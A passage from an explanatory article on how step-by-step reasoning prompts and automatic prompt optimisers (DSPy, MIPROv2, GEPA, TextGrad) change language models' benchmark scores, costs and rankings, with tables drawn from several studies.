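| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MMLU-Pro | 16.2 | 43.4% | 34 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU-Pro | 11.4 | 39.6% | 28 | 0 |

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, largely because MMLU-Pro has about four times the share of questions with equations. The gain from reasoning also helps to explain why Nalbandyan and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied widely between prompts, since only some of their prompts asked for reasoning. On a benchmark like this, whether the model reasons affects accuracy far more than ordinary rewording of the prompt does.

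Benchmark subjects can involve more calculation than their names suggest. Llama-3.1-70B's score on the business questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 44.0% to 67.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that many of these questions involve computations about money.

The paper's best-known claim is that questions with an equals sign account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU, but the share ranges from 9.8% to 100% across the 14 models, with a median of about 62%. Llama-3.1-70B's share is 94%, but it gained only 1.9 points in total, so a difference of a few tenths of a point would change that share a lot. The claim is much better supported on MMLU-Pro, where the median is about 89%.

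The equals sign is also a rough marker of calculation. It misses logic puzzles and other multi-step problems without equations, and it depends partly on what the model wrote. The finding that most of the benefit comes from calculation looks solid for MMLU-Pro. For MMLU it is more of a tendency, and the weakest model, Llama-2-7B, made nearly all of its six-point gain on questions with no equals sign.

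The measured gain from a reasoning prompt also depends on the prompt it is compared with. Many chat models reason on difficult problems without being asked, so Sprague and colleagues used direct-answer prompts that told them not to, with wording such as "immediately generate the answer", and checked that the answers came near the start of the replies. Their gains therefore measure the difference between reasoning and being prevented from reasoning. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt that neither requested nor discouraged reasoning could change accuracy much less.

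Their GPQA results are best ignored, because something probably went wrong in the set-up. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28%, close to blind guessing, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 25%, although Epoch AI measured a version of it at 55% on the GPQA Diamond questions. These figures are therefore not evidence that reasoning fails to help on graduate-level science.

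### Comparisons that add only reasoning

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) give better figures for GPQA in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They used DSPy to write prompts and HELM, an established testing framework, to score the replies. Two of their prompts had the same instruction and no demonstrations, but one asked only for the answer and the other asked for reasoning first. The table shows accuracy without and then with the reasoning. HeadQA is a set of medical exam questions.

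| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 41.7% → 66.2% | 35.2% → 50.0% | 76.9% → 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% → 67.6% | 41.7% → 52.5% | 86.4% → 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% → 68.5% | 55.8% → 55.8% | 81.7% → 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.3% → 75.3% | 54.5% → 59.2% | 88.5% → 89.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7% → 79.7% | 62.1% → 61.4% | 88.7% → 92.2% |
| o3 Mini | 78.4% → 76.2% | 66.6% → 66.4% | 90.9% → 90.0% |

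The 95% intervals around single scores extend about 2 to 5 points either way, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The large gains are real, and they vary greatly by model. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 24.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 14.8 on GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2 points on MMLU-Pro and none on GPQA.

On HeadQA, adding reasoning to the DSPy template raised the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B by more than 4 points each, but this mostly recovered accuracy lost in switching from HELM's own template. With HELM's template, which also omits reasoning, GPT-4o scored 90.6% and Llama 85.4%, so the gains don't clearly contradict the idea that reasoning does little for recall. Only Qwen3 4B scored clearly higher with reasoning than with either template without it.

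This study required replies to stay under 200 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 150 English words. In experiments by Sprague and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote an average of 940 characters on MMLU-Pro before reaching its answer, which would probably exceed that limit. A higher limit might have produced larger gains.

Both studies also ran each prompt once, with settings that make a model pick its most probable output. These settings don't remove all randomness. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to zero and still got different answers when they repeated the same question with the same prompt. When they counted a question as correct only if all 100 replies were right, most of their prompts barely beat random guessing.

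The repeated trials also show that a prompt's effect on one question is a poor guide to its overall effect. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" raised or lowered GPT-4o's success rate on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, but these changes balanced out over the full set. Testing a reasoning prompt on only three or four questions could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about it.

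Aali and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning more strictly on MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute a value from a patient's notes. They compared three pairs of prompts, two of which came from prompt optimisers. Both prompts in a pair had the same instructions and demonstrations, but only one included reasoning. The table gives the average and standard deviation across the three prompts with reasoning and across the three without.

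| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.7% ± 3.5 | 21.7% ± 1.0 | 13.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 19.9% ± 1.0 | 26.8% ± 0.2 | 6.9 points |

Once the models reasoned step by step, the choice among the three prompts made little difference. This finding is tentative because each group had only three prompts.

The groups are not quite perfectly matched, because one of the prompts without reasoning used HELM's original template, while its counterpart with reasoning used a DSPy template. For Qwen3 4B, switching to the DSPy template without adding reasoning raised the score from 4.7% to 11.5%. Using the 11.5% score instead of HELM's lowers the model's gain from reasoning from 13.0 points to about 10.7. The same correction slightly raises GPT-4o's gain, so reasoning clearly helped both models.

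However, MedCalc-Bench tests calculation, and the model has to produce a value instead of choosing a letter. Written steps should help most on this kind of task, so a 13-point gain there is no reason to expect a similar gain on questions about dates, definitions or drug names.

### Models trained to reason before answering

o3 Mini is the only model in Aali and colleagues' table that did not improve on any of the three benchmarks. Its scores fell by 2.2, 0.2 and 0.9 points, all small enough to be chance. OpenAI released it in January 2025 as a reasoning model. Developers train such models by rewarding correct final answers, and the models learn to reason at length before they reply, whether or not they are prompted to. Telling them to think step by step therefore mostly repeats what they learned in training.

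A prompt that doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning can skew a comparison between models. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini scored 33.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20.6% with the DSPy template that asked only for the answer. When the template asked for reasoning, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. The initial gap of nearly 13 points arose because o3 Mini reasoned before answering under the first template and Claude did not.

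Asking a model to reason step by step is only partly redundant, because some models can run with or without built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a mode in which it reasons at length before replying, but Aali and colleagues tested it without this mode, and the written request raised its MedCalc-Bench score by almost 15 points.

Many newer models let the user choose how much the model reasons, typically through a reasoning effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. At higher levels, the model generates more text before the answer, which takes longer and costs more. Changing the setting can change a score even when the prompt stays the same. In the notation used earlier, S(M, P) becomes S(M, P, r), where r is the effort level.

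Two results for the same model under the same template may therefore not be comparable. In Brittlebench, for example, GPT-5 scored below Qwen3-32B, perhaps because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. A leaderboard could list GPT-5 at high effort under the same name, with a very different score.

Tests that compare the leading models of 2026 with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning are hard to find, but high scores no longer depend on that request. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond with the Artificial Analysis template, which doesn't ask for reasoning.

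## How automatic prompt optimisers work

An evaluator who has decided to use demonstrations and ask for reasoning still has to choose which solved questions to include, their order, and the instruction to place above them. People who do this by hand try a few versions and keep the one that seems to work best. A prompt optimiser automates this trial and error, scoring each version on sample questions with known answers.

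### The search problem

In the notation used earlier, a prompt is P(x) = I + E + x. The model M and the answer key stay fixed, and the optimiser looks for the instructions I and demonstrations E that give the highest average mark on v sample questions:

(I\*, E\*) = the I and E that maximise (1/v) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_v)

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) state the task in nearly this form in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, and explain why nobody can solve it exactly. The instructions can be any text, sample questions are usually few, and every trial costs money. Their optimisers also have no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so they can't calculate which change of wording would help and can only try prompts and look at the outputs.

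The demonstrations alone allow far too many combinations to test. There are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ways to choose and order three demonstrations from 100 solved questions. Scoring each combination on 100 questions would take about 97 million replies. An optimiser instead tries perhaps a few dozen prompts, and the methods differ mainly in how they pick them.

The optimiser uses some of the sample questions (the training set) as material for new prompts and others (the validation set) to choose the best prompt. The reported score should come from a third set, the test set, which played no part in the search.

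### How DSPy writes a prompt

DSPy is an open-source Python framework that Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues introduced in *DSPy* (2023). It includes several optimisers, but its basic function is to turn a short task description into a full prompt. The description can be as short as `question -> answer`, with the input on the left and the output on the right. From this, DSPy generates a message that lists the two fields, shows how to lay out the reply with a marker line above each field, and ends with the default instruction "Given the fields `question`, produce the fields `answer`."

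The field names affect the output because they are part of the prompt. The DSPy tutorial for new users builds a poem generator from `subject -> haiku`, and just changing `haiku` to `limerick` produces a limerick. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the description might be `question, options -> answer`.

The user also chooses a module, which determines how the model approaches the task. With Predict, the model answers directly, while ChainOfThought adds a reasoning field before the answer. Demonstrations go into the prompt as if they were earlier exchanges in the same conversation.

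All this happens before any optimisation, but it can change a score. In Aali and colleagues' tests, switching from HELM's template to DSPy's more than doubled Qwen3 4B's score on MedCalc-Bench. According to DSPy's *Adapters*, when the default parser can't find the markers in a reply, DSPy runs the request again and has the model answer in JSON, a standard data format. A model tested entirely inside DSPy therefore gets a second chance that it wouldn't get under Epoch AI's strict rule for GPQA Diamond.

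To optimise the prompt, the user supplies the program, some training questions and a function, called a metric, that scores each reply. For multiple-choice questions, the metric can give one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

### Bootstrap few-shot with random search

This method makes demonstrations out of the model's own successful answers. Benchmarks usually come with the correct letter but no worked reasoning, and bootstrapping produces the reasoning without a human author. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes the current procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

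1. Run the model on the training questions, with some plain question-and-answer pairs in the prompt to get it started.
2. Mark the replies. Keep the correct ones, including any reasoning, and throw away the rest.
3. Put a few of the kept replies into the prompt as demonstrations (at most four by default), and fill any spare places with plain question-and-answer pairs.
4. Repeat with the training questions in a different random order and a different number of demonstrations, which gives a new candidate prompt each time.
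5. Score every candidate on the validation questions and return the best.

Before the model answers a training question, the program removes that question from the examples in the prompt so the model can't copy the answer. The candidates always include a prompt with no examples, so the winning prompt can't score lower than that one on the validation questions, although it can on new questions.

Step 2 marks only the final letter, which is a weakness on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answers to 12 of 20 training questions and guesses on the other eight. With four options, it will guess about two of the eight correctly. That gives about 14 candidate demonstrations, about two of which contain bad reasoning that happened to end in the right letter. Such accidents are rarer with ten options, as in most MMLU-Pro questions.

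### MIPROv2

Bootstrapping leaves the instruction alone. MIPROv2, the version of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' optimiser that DSPy now supplies, searches over instructions and demonstrations together.

The optimiser starts by bootstrapping several sets of demonstrations. A language model, called the proposer, then drafts several instructions. The optimiser gives it a summary of the training data, a description of the program and some successful replies to help it tailor the instructions to the task. In most experiments, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the proposer and the much smaller Llama-3-8B to answer the questions.

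In the last stage, MIPROv2 searches for the best pairing of an instruction with a set of demonstrations. Ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations make 100 possible prompts, and scoring all of them on 100 questions would take 10,000 replies. MIPROv2 uses Bayesian search to avoid this. It tries one pairing at a time on a small random batch of questions, updates a statistical model that estimates which choices tend to go with high scores, and uses the estimates to pick the next pairing. A batch of 25 questions gives a noisy score, so the optimiser periodically takes the pairing with the best average so far and scores it on the full set of questions. It finally selects the pairing with the highest score on the full set.

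The search can only choose from instructions that the proposer has already drafted, so it cannot fix a problem that every draft fails to address.

### A small run from start to finish

The following invented run follows these steps. An evaluator has 20 training questions and 50 validation questions. Each has four options, and many are like the earlier question about the cost of 48 vials. Under every prompt, the model reasons before it answers.

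The model gets 14 of the 20 training questions right. The optimiser turns four of the correct replies into two sets of two demonstrations, and the proposer drafts one new instruction. With two instructions and three choices of demonstrations (none, set 1 or set 2), there are six possible prompts. The optimiser can therefore skip the Bayesian search and score each prompt on all 50 validation questions, which takes 300 replies.

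| Instruction | No demonstrations | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 35 right (70%) | 36 right (72%) | 38 right (76%) |
| New | 38 right (76%) | 37 right (74%) | 41 right (82%) |

The new instruction with set 2 wins. Before optimisation, the only text about the task was DSPy's default sentence:

> Given the fields `question`, `options`, produce the fields `answer`.

The winning prompt replaces that sentence and adds two demonstrations. The first is the vial question, shortened here:

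> Choose the correct option. Look for words such as "not" or "except" before you start. Write out each calculation, and check whether a discount or fee applies to the whole amount or only part of it. Finish with a single letter from A to D.
>
> *Solved example:* A clinic orders 48 vials at $15 each … (A) $648 (B) $675 (C) $678 (D) $750. *Reasoning:* The vials cost 48 × 15 = 720. The discount covers only the vials, so they come to 720 × 0.9 = 648. Delivery brings the total to 678. *Answer:* C

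Set 1 gains one question under the default instruction and loses one under the new instruction. A difference of one question means nothing by itself, but optimisers test combinations because the best instruction and the best demonstrations, picked separately, may not work best together. The winner leads the next-best prompts by only three questions in 50, which could also be luck. Picking the highest of six noisy scores inflates the winner's score, so 82% is not a fair estimate of its accuracy on new questions.

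### GEPA and TextGrad

MIPROv2's search learns from scores, and a score of zero doesn't reveal what went wrong. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, has a language model read the failures and rewrite the instruction accordingly. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that starts from a simple prompt and repeats until the budget runs out:

1. Pick one of the prompts found so far.
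2. Run it on a few training questions, three by default in DSPy.
3. Show a "reflection" model the current instruction, the replies, their scores and any written feedback, and have it write a better instruction.
4. Try the new instruction on the same few questions. If the score hasn't improved, discard it.
5. If it has improved, score the new prompt on all the validation questions and add it to the collection.

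At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation questions.

Suppose the model chooses B, $675, for the vial question because it applied the discount to the delivery charge too. The feedback could include the right answer and a note that the discount covers only the vials. The reflection model might then add the line about checking what a discount applies to.

The evaluator has to supply that feedback. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, a metric that returns only a number still works, but the reflection model then receives little more than the score. Multiple-choice benchmarks without explanations are a fairly poor source of feedback because the evaluator can report only the correct letter. Step 4 is also a weak test. The feedback may have included the answers to the three questions, so a new instruction may improve accuracy on those questions without helping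 on others. The full validation in step 5 is meant to catch this.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA picks a prompt to revise. Here is an invented case with three prompts and four validation questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

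A simple search would always revise A, the highest-scoring prompt. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that gets the best result on at least one question, then drops any that another prompt equals or beats on every question. It drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on question 3. It keeps B, despite its low score, because B gets the best result on question 4, so its instruction must contain something that helps there. GEPA then picks a prompt to revise at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each gets the best result. A therefore has a three in four chance of being picked, and B has a one in four chance.

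Pareto selection seems to help. Agrawal and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on four tasks, none of them a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found an average gain of 12.4 points with Pareto selection, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the best prompt.

The evidence on whether instructions or demonstrations matter more has shifted. In 2024, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that optimising demonstrations alone beat optimising instructions alone on nearly every task. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's combination of instructions and demonstrations on all six of their tasks. They credit both GEPA's design and newer models' better instruction-following. That is plausible, but the models, tasks and method all changed between the two papers, so comparing the results can't separate the effects of each change.

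*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) also relies on written criticism. It is modelled on neural network training, where a gradient shows which way to adjust each number in the network, but it uses the criticism in place of a calculated gradient. One call to a language model criticises the reply, another explains how the prompt should change in light of the criticism, and a third rewrites the prompt.

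TextGrad can also revise text other than prompts. The paper reports that it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA from 51% to 55% by revising the model's answers to individual questions during the test. That gain doesn't measure how much a better prompt template would help.

### What a better prompt can change

Much of what an optimiser finds may be a way to get answers in the right form. In one of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' tasks, Llama-3-8B had to decide from 13 patient features whether someone had heart disease. It scored 26.8% with the unoptimised program and 79.2% with bootstrapped demonstrations. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no cases right, so the low starting score suggests that many answers failed for reasons other than poor medical judgement, perhaps because they were in the wrong form.

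Agrawal and colleagues showed the same kind of effect in reverse by using GEPA to search for prompts that lower accuracy. One prompt it found scattered trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins among the instructions, and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. The model could still do the mathematics, but most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

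Optimised demonstrations can also introduce reasoning that the original prompt didn't ask for. Khattab and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 school maths word problems from GSM8K with a prompt that asked only for an answer. Accuracy was 25.2%, and it rose to 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. When they read the resulting prompt, they found that it let the model work through the problem in the answer field. The metric scored only the final number, so replies that included reasoning could pass, and the optimiser kept them as examples. Anyone measuring what demonstrations contribute needs to check for this, because part of the gain may come from chain of thought.

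A prompt can also point the model to likely mistakes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave TextGrad a counting task and a prompt that already said "Think step by step." TextGrad rewrote the prompt to have the model list every item with its quantity, check whether each item was relevant, and double-check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The model could already count, but it did so more carefully with a procedure to follow.

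Rewording a prompt won't help a model recall a date it never learned, but the prompt can include the date. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for a recently introduced AMD chip. When a program failed, the feedback could include relevant passages from technical manuals, and GEPA worked the new facts from these passages into the instruction. With a single optimised prompt, the programs' average use of the chip's vector-processing capacity rose from 4.25% to 26.85%.

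That worked because every task involved the same chip. On a benchmark as broad as MMLU, an optimised prompt, like ordinary demonstrations, should add little knowledge unless the training questions overlap with the test questions.

A second model can also add knowledge to the prompt. DSPy lets a stronger model produce the demonstrations, and GEPA usually has a strong model rewrite the instructions for a cheaper one. In both cases, the prompt can contain facts or solution methods that the tested model lacked, and its score then partly reflects the stronger model's abilities.

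### Fine-tuning, voting and writing prompts by hand

Fine-tuning changes M, whereas prompt optimisation changes only P. Both can use the same data. For example, DSPy has a tool that fine-tunes the model on successful replies from bootstrapping instead of placing them in the prompt. But fine-tuning requires a way to change the weights, which the makers of the largest models often don't offer. An optimised prompt is readable text that can be used with any model that accepts messages, and deleting it leaves the model unchanged.

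Voting doesn't change the model and can use the same prompt throughout. The evaluator collects several replies to each question and takes the most common letter as the answer. Suppose a model picks the right letter in 60% of its replies to a question and the same wrong letter in the other 40%. A vote of five independent replies is then right about 68% of the time. If the model picks the right letter in only 40% of its replies and the same wrong letter in the rest, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32%.

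Published results sometimes combine voting with optimisation. In Khattab and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% with one optimised chain-of-thought program and 81.6% when several such programs voted. The extra 8.7 points come from running more programs on every question, so comparing the 81.6% with the score from a single unoptimised prompt would overstate the gain from optimisation.

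Writing prompts by hand is the method closest to automatic optimisation, because a person could in principle write any prompt that a program finds. The two differ mostly in how many versions get a proper test. People can also write good prompts. In the same experiments, demonstrations with human-written reasoning scored 72.4%, practically the same as the 72.9% from bootstrapping. Bootstrapping saved the work of writing out the reasoning.

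### What optimisation costs

The search is cheap. According to DSPy's documentation, a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes ten minutes, though large models or datasets can raise the cost to tens of dollars. In Aali and colleagues' tests with DSPy and HELM, the most expensive run cost less than $10. They tried 16 candidates using bootstrap few-shot with random search and 13 using MIPROv2, with at most 100 validation questions, so testing every candidate on every question would take no more than 1,600 replies.

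GEPA can need more runs. Agrawal and colleagues used between 1,839 and 7,051 per task with Qwen3 8B, most of them to score candidate prompts on validation questions. GEPA calls the reflection model far less often, but those calls often cost more in total when that model is much more expensive than the one under test.

The larger expense can be the longer prompt, which the evaluator pays for again with every question. Aali and colleagues counted the tokens that each method added to HELM's baseline prompt:

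| Method | Extra prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|
| DSPy template, answer only | 138 |
| DSPy template with reasoning | 164 |
| Bootstrap few-shot with random search | 1,741 |
| MIPROv2 | 1,816 |

The request for reasoning accounts for only 26 of the 164 tokens. Nearly all the extra length in the last two rows comes from demonstrations, even though Aali and colleagues allowed no more than three. Over the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, 1,741 extra tokens per question add up to about 21 million, compared with 2 million for the reasoning template. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, those extra tokens would cost $21 and $2 respectively, so the additional cost of a single pass through the benchmark would exceed the cost of the search. GEPA's prompts are often shorter because they contain no demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues found them up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

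These counts understate the cost of reasoning because they leave out the text the model writes. Aali and colleagues limited replies to 200 tokens, which kept that cost small in their tests. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add about 12 million tokens over MMLU-Pro. Companies usually charge several times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads.

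## How much optimised prompts raise scores and change rankings

Aali and colleagues found that automatically optimised prompts, which can cost less than $10 to produce, raised scores by an average of about six points over standard hand-written prompts. They also scored prompts between these two and found that most of the gain came from asking the model to reason before it answers, which requires one extra field in the template and no search.

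### How the DSPy and HELM study worked

The study covers six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. Four of its seven benchmarks are multiple-choice knowledge tests: MMLU-Pro (a sample of 1,000 questions), GPQA (446), HeadQA (1,000) and MedBullets (308 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam). GSM8K and MedCalc-Bench (1,000 questions each) require a calculated answer. In Medec, the model must decide whether each of 597 medical notes contains an error.

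Every model took every benchmark with five prompts:

- **HELM baseline:** HELM's hand-written template, with no demonstrations and no request for reasoning.
- **DSPy template:** the same instruction in DSPy's layout, asking only for the answer.
- **DSPy template with reasoning:** the same again, with a field for reasoning before the answer.
- **Bootstrap few-shot with random search:** the reasoning template plus up to three demonstrations that the optimiser selected.
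- **MIPROv2:** a new instruction as well as up to three demonstrations, again with reasoning.

The optimisers built their demonstrations from training questions and compared prompts on separate validation questions, without using the test questions. HELM then scored all the replies by the same rules. Some baseline scores came from runs on HELM's public leaderboard with matching settings, but those runs may still differ from the DSPy runs in small ways besides the prompt.

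Aali and colleagues give a 95% interval around each score, but the interval doesn't include variation between optimiser runs. They ran each optimiser once per model and benchmark, and a second run could have returned a different prompt with a different score.

### Where the average gain comes from

The table shows the average over all six models and seven benchmarks.

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Change from the row above |
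|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 60.5% | |
| DSPy template, answer only | 61.4% | +0.9 points |
| DSPy template with reasoning | 66.2% | +4.8 points |
| The two optimisers | 66.3% | +0.1 points |

Reasoning accounts for more than 80% of the gain, while the search, the part that needs an optimiser, adds 0.1 points.

The search adds that tenth of a point to a prompt that already asks for reasoning. An optimiser that starts from an answer-only prompt can raise accuracy more. For example, bootstrapping more than doubled GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, partly by letting the model write out its reasoning. An evaluator who compares only the first and last rows of the table would credit the optimiser with the whole 5.8 points.

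Three of the seven benchmarks aren't multiple-choice knowledge tests, so the average across all seven could be misleading for those that are. The next table leaves those three out. It gives averages for the four models in the first version of the paper (Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and o3 Mini), and the last column averages the results for the two optimisers.

| Benchmark | HELM baseline | DSPy template | Reasoning added | Optimised |
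|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70.4% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| GPQA | 53.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 59.6% |
| HeadQA | 89.8% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| MedBullets | 70.1% | 70.8% | 74.1% | 74.2% |

Reasoning adds 2 to 4 points on each benchmark, and the prompt search adds at most 0.8. HeadQA scores barely change, probably because they started at about 90%.

Optimised prompts can sound impressive without improving accuracy. For MedCalc-Bench, MIPROv2 produced an instruction that tells the model it is a medical expert in a busy emergency room and warns that "The patient's life may depend on your accuracy." The four models averaged 30.3% on that benchmark with MIPROv2's prompts and 30.6% with the plain reasoning template.

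*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a more elaborate search finds better prompts, using all 57 subjects of MMLU and Gemma 1.1 7B, a small, older model. One method used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the candidate prompts. The other left that model unchanged, had it write prompts after seeing a few random examples, and kept the ones that scored best. Reinforcement learning did help on MMLU, reaching 55.9% against 54.1% for the simpler method (the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 2.7 points), but it cost more than three times as much per run ($9.57 against $2.63).

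Chen also compared the simple method with GEPA on six other tasks, none of them a multiple-choice knowledge test. Chen found that, for GPT-4.1 Mini, the simple method matched GEPA's average score with fewer than half as many runs. The two methods aren't interchangeable, because GEPA did better on some of the tasks and worse on others.

### Why prompts might matter less once a model reasons

In the first version of their paper, Aali and colleagues explain mathematically why the search has a small effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the runner-up 25%, a margin of 35 points. To change the model's preferred answer, a new prompt has to shift at least half of that margin, 17.5 points, from the right answer to the runner-up.

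When the model reasons first, its answer depends on which line of reasoning it happens to write:

P(answer) = sum over all lines of reasoning of P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

If the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, the answer probabilities can't shift by more than the reasoning probabilities do. Aali and colleagues argue that reasoning also widens the margin between the top two options, because many different valid lines of reasoning end in the same answer. Ordinary prompt changes would then be too small to change the answer, except on questions where two options are nearly tied.

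I'd be a poor guide to take the inequality as proof, though.

The inequality doesn't show that margins are wider or that different prompts lead to similar reasoning, and the paper measures neither. It also applies to an average over many lines of reasoning, but a model at temperature zero writes only one.

The spread of a model's scores across benchmarks is weak evidence of how much its score on any one benchmark depends on the prompt, though the paper also treats a smaller spread as a sign of lower sensitivity to prompts. The standard deviation of Claude's seven benchmark scores fell from 22.6 points with HELM's template to 18.8 with the reasoning template. This figure falls whenever a model improves most on its worst benchmark, and Claude's score on its worst one, MedCalc-Bench, rose by 14 points.

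### Large changes behind small averages

The new template adds only 0.9 points on average, but it moved some scores a great deal. On GPQA, it took Llama 3.3 70B from 40.4% to 55.8% with no demonstrations and no request for reasoning. Adding the request then changed nothing. The other models' GPQA scores moved less evenly:

| Model | HELM baseline | DSPy template | Reasoning added | Bootstrap few-shot | MIPROv2 |
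|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0% | 62.1% | 61.4% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 54.5% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 49.3% | 47.8% |
| o3 Mini | 57.6% | 66.6% | 66.4% | 65.5% | 68.4% |

o3 Mini gained 9 points from the template alone, about 40 questions out of 446. The template contains no chemistry or physics, and o3 Mini reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to. The likeliest explanation is that DSPy's layout led to more replies that the scoring program could read, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

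However, the same template lowered Gemini's score on GSM8K from 84.0% to 77.3% and Claude's on Medec from 62.8% to 58.3%. Gains and losses like these mostly cancel out, so a change of layout can appear to make little difference on average.

The optimisers' effects also vary by benchmark. On GPQA, GPT-4o scored 3.2 and 4.7 points lower with the two optimisers' prompts than with the plain reasoning template. On MMLU-Pro, bootstrapping raised its score by 3.5 points. The 95% intervals around these scores extend 3 to 5 points either way, so some of this variation is probably noise.

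On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored 44.9% with HELM's template and 68.6% with an optimised prompt. Most of that 23.7-point gain came from switching to the DSPy template with reasoning, which scored 66.2% before optimisation. Searching for a better prompt added the other 2.4 points.

Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, did worse with the optimised prompt. It scored 64.7% with HELM's template, 68.5% with the reasoning template and 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt. An optimiser is supposed to reject a prompt that lowers accuracy by 12 points, but this one had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 68.5%, the 95% interval on 35 questions extends about 15 points either way, so a much worse prompt can easily score higher.

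### Why the reported gain grew from four points to six

The first version of the paper, posted in November 2025, reported an average gain of 4 points and ranking changes on three of the seven benchmarks. The later version reports an average gain of 6 points and ranking changes on five. The average rose because Aali and colleagues added two models with large gains, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B, not because the optimisers improved. The original four models still average about 4 points, so the two new ones must have averaged a little over 9 for the six-model average to be 5.8.

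How much a standard prompt understates scores on average therefore depends on which models are tested. o3 Mini gained only about 2 points in the first version, and a study of reasoning models might have found a similar average.

The number of changed rankings also depends on how many models are tested. Four models form six pairs and six models form 15, so with six there are more chances for at least one pair to swap places. The share of pairs that swapped is a fairer comparison. It was 7% in the first version (3 of 42, with six pairs on each of seven benchmarks) and 12% in the later one (13 of 105). The rankings on GPQA and Medec changed only because Llama moved up.

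These counts compare each model's baseline score with its best score under any of the five prompts. Picking the best score afterwards inflates every model's result somewhat, but the three swaps in the first version also appear when every model gets the same unoptimised reasoning template. On GSM8K, Gemini scored 84.0% and GPT-4o 81.1% with HELM's template, but with the reasoning template Gemini scored 83.1% and GPT-4o 90.7%. In the other two swaps, Claude moved ahead of o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench.

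### Kendall's tau and the SAP study

Kendall's tau turns a count of swapped pairs into a rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Like Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Five models form ten pairs, so each pair that swaps order lowers tau by 0.2. In the later version of the DSPy and HELM study, 92 pairs kept their order and 13 swapped across all the benchmarks combined, so tau is (92 − 13)/105 ≈ 0.75.

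*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025), a study by the software company SAP and Stanford University, found much less agreement. It tested five models from 2024, labelled A to E for confidentiality. Three are closed, and two are open-weight models with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. TextGrad rewrote the instructions for each model, and in a separate experiment a light version of MIPRO chose instructions and demonstrations together. GPT-4o was the critic that proposed improvements.

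| Benchmark | τ after TextGrad | τ after MIPRO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| OpenbookQA | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 0.11 | −0.11 |

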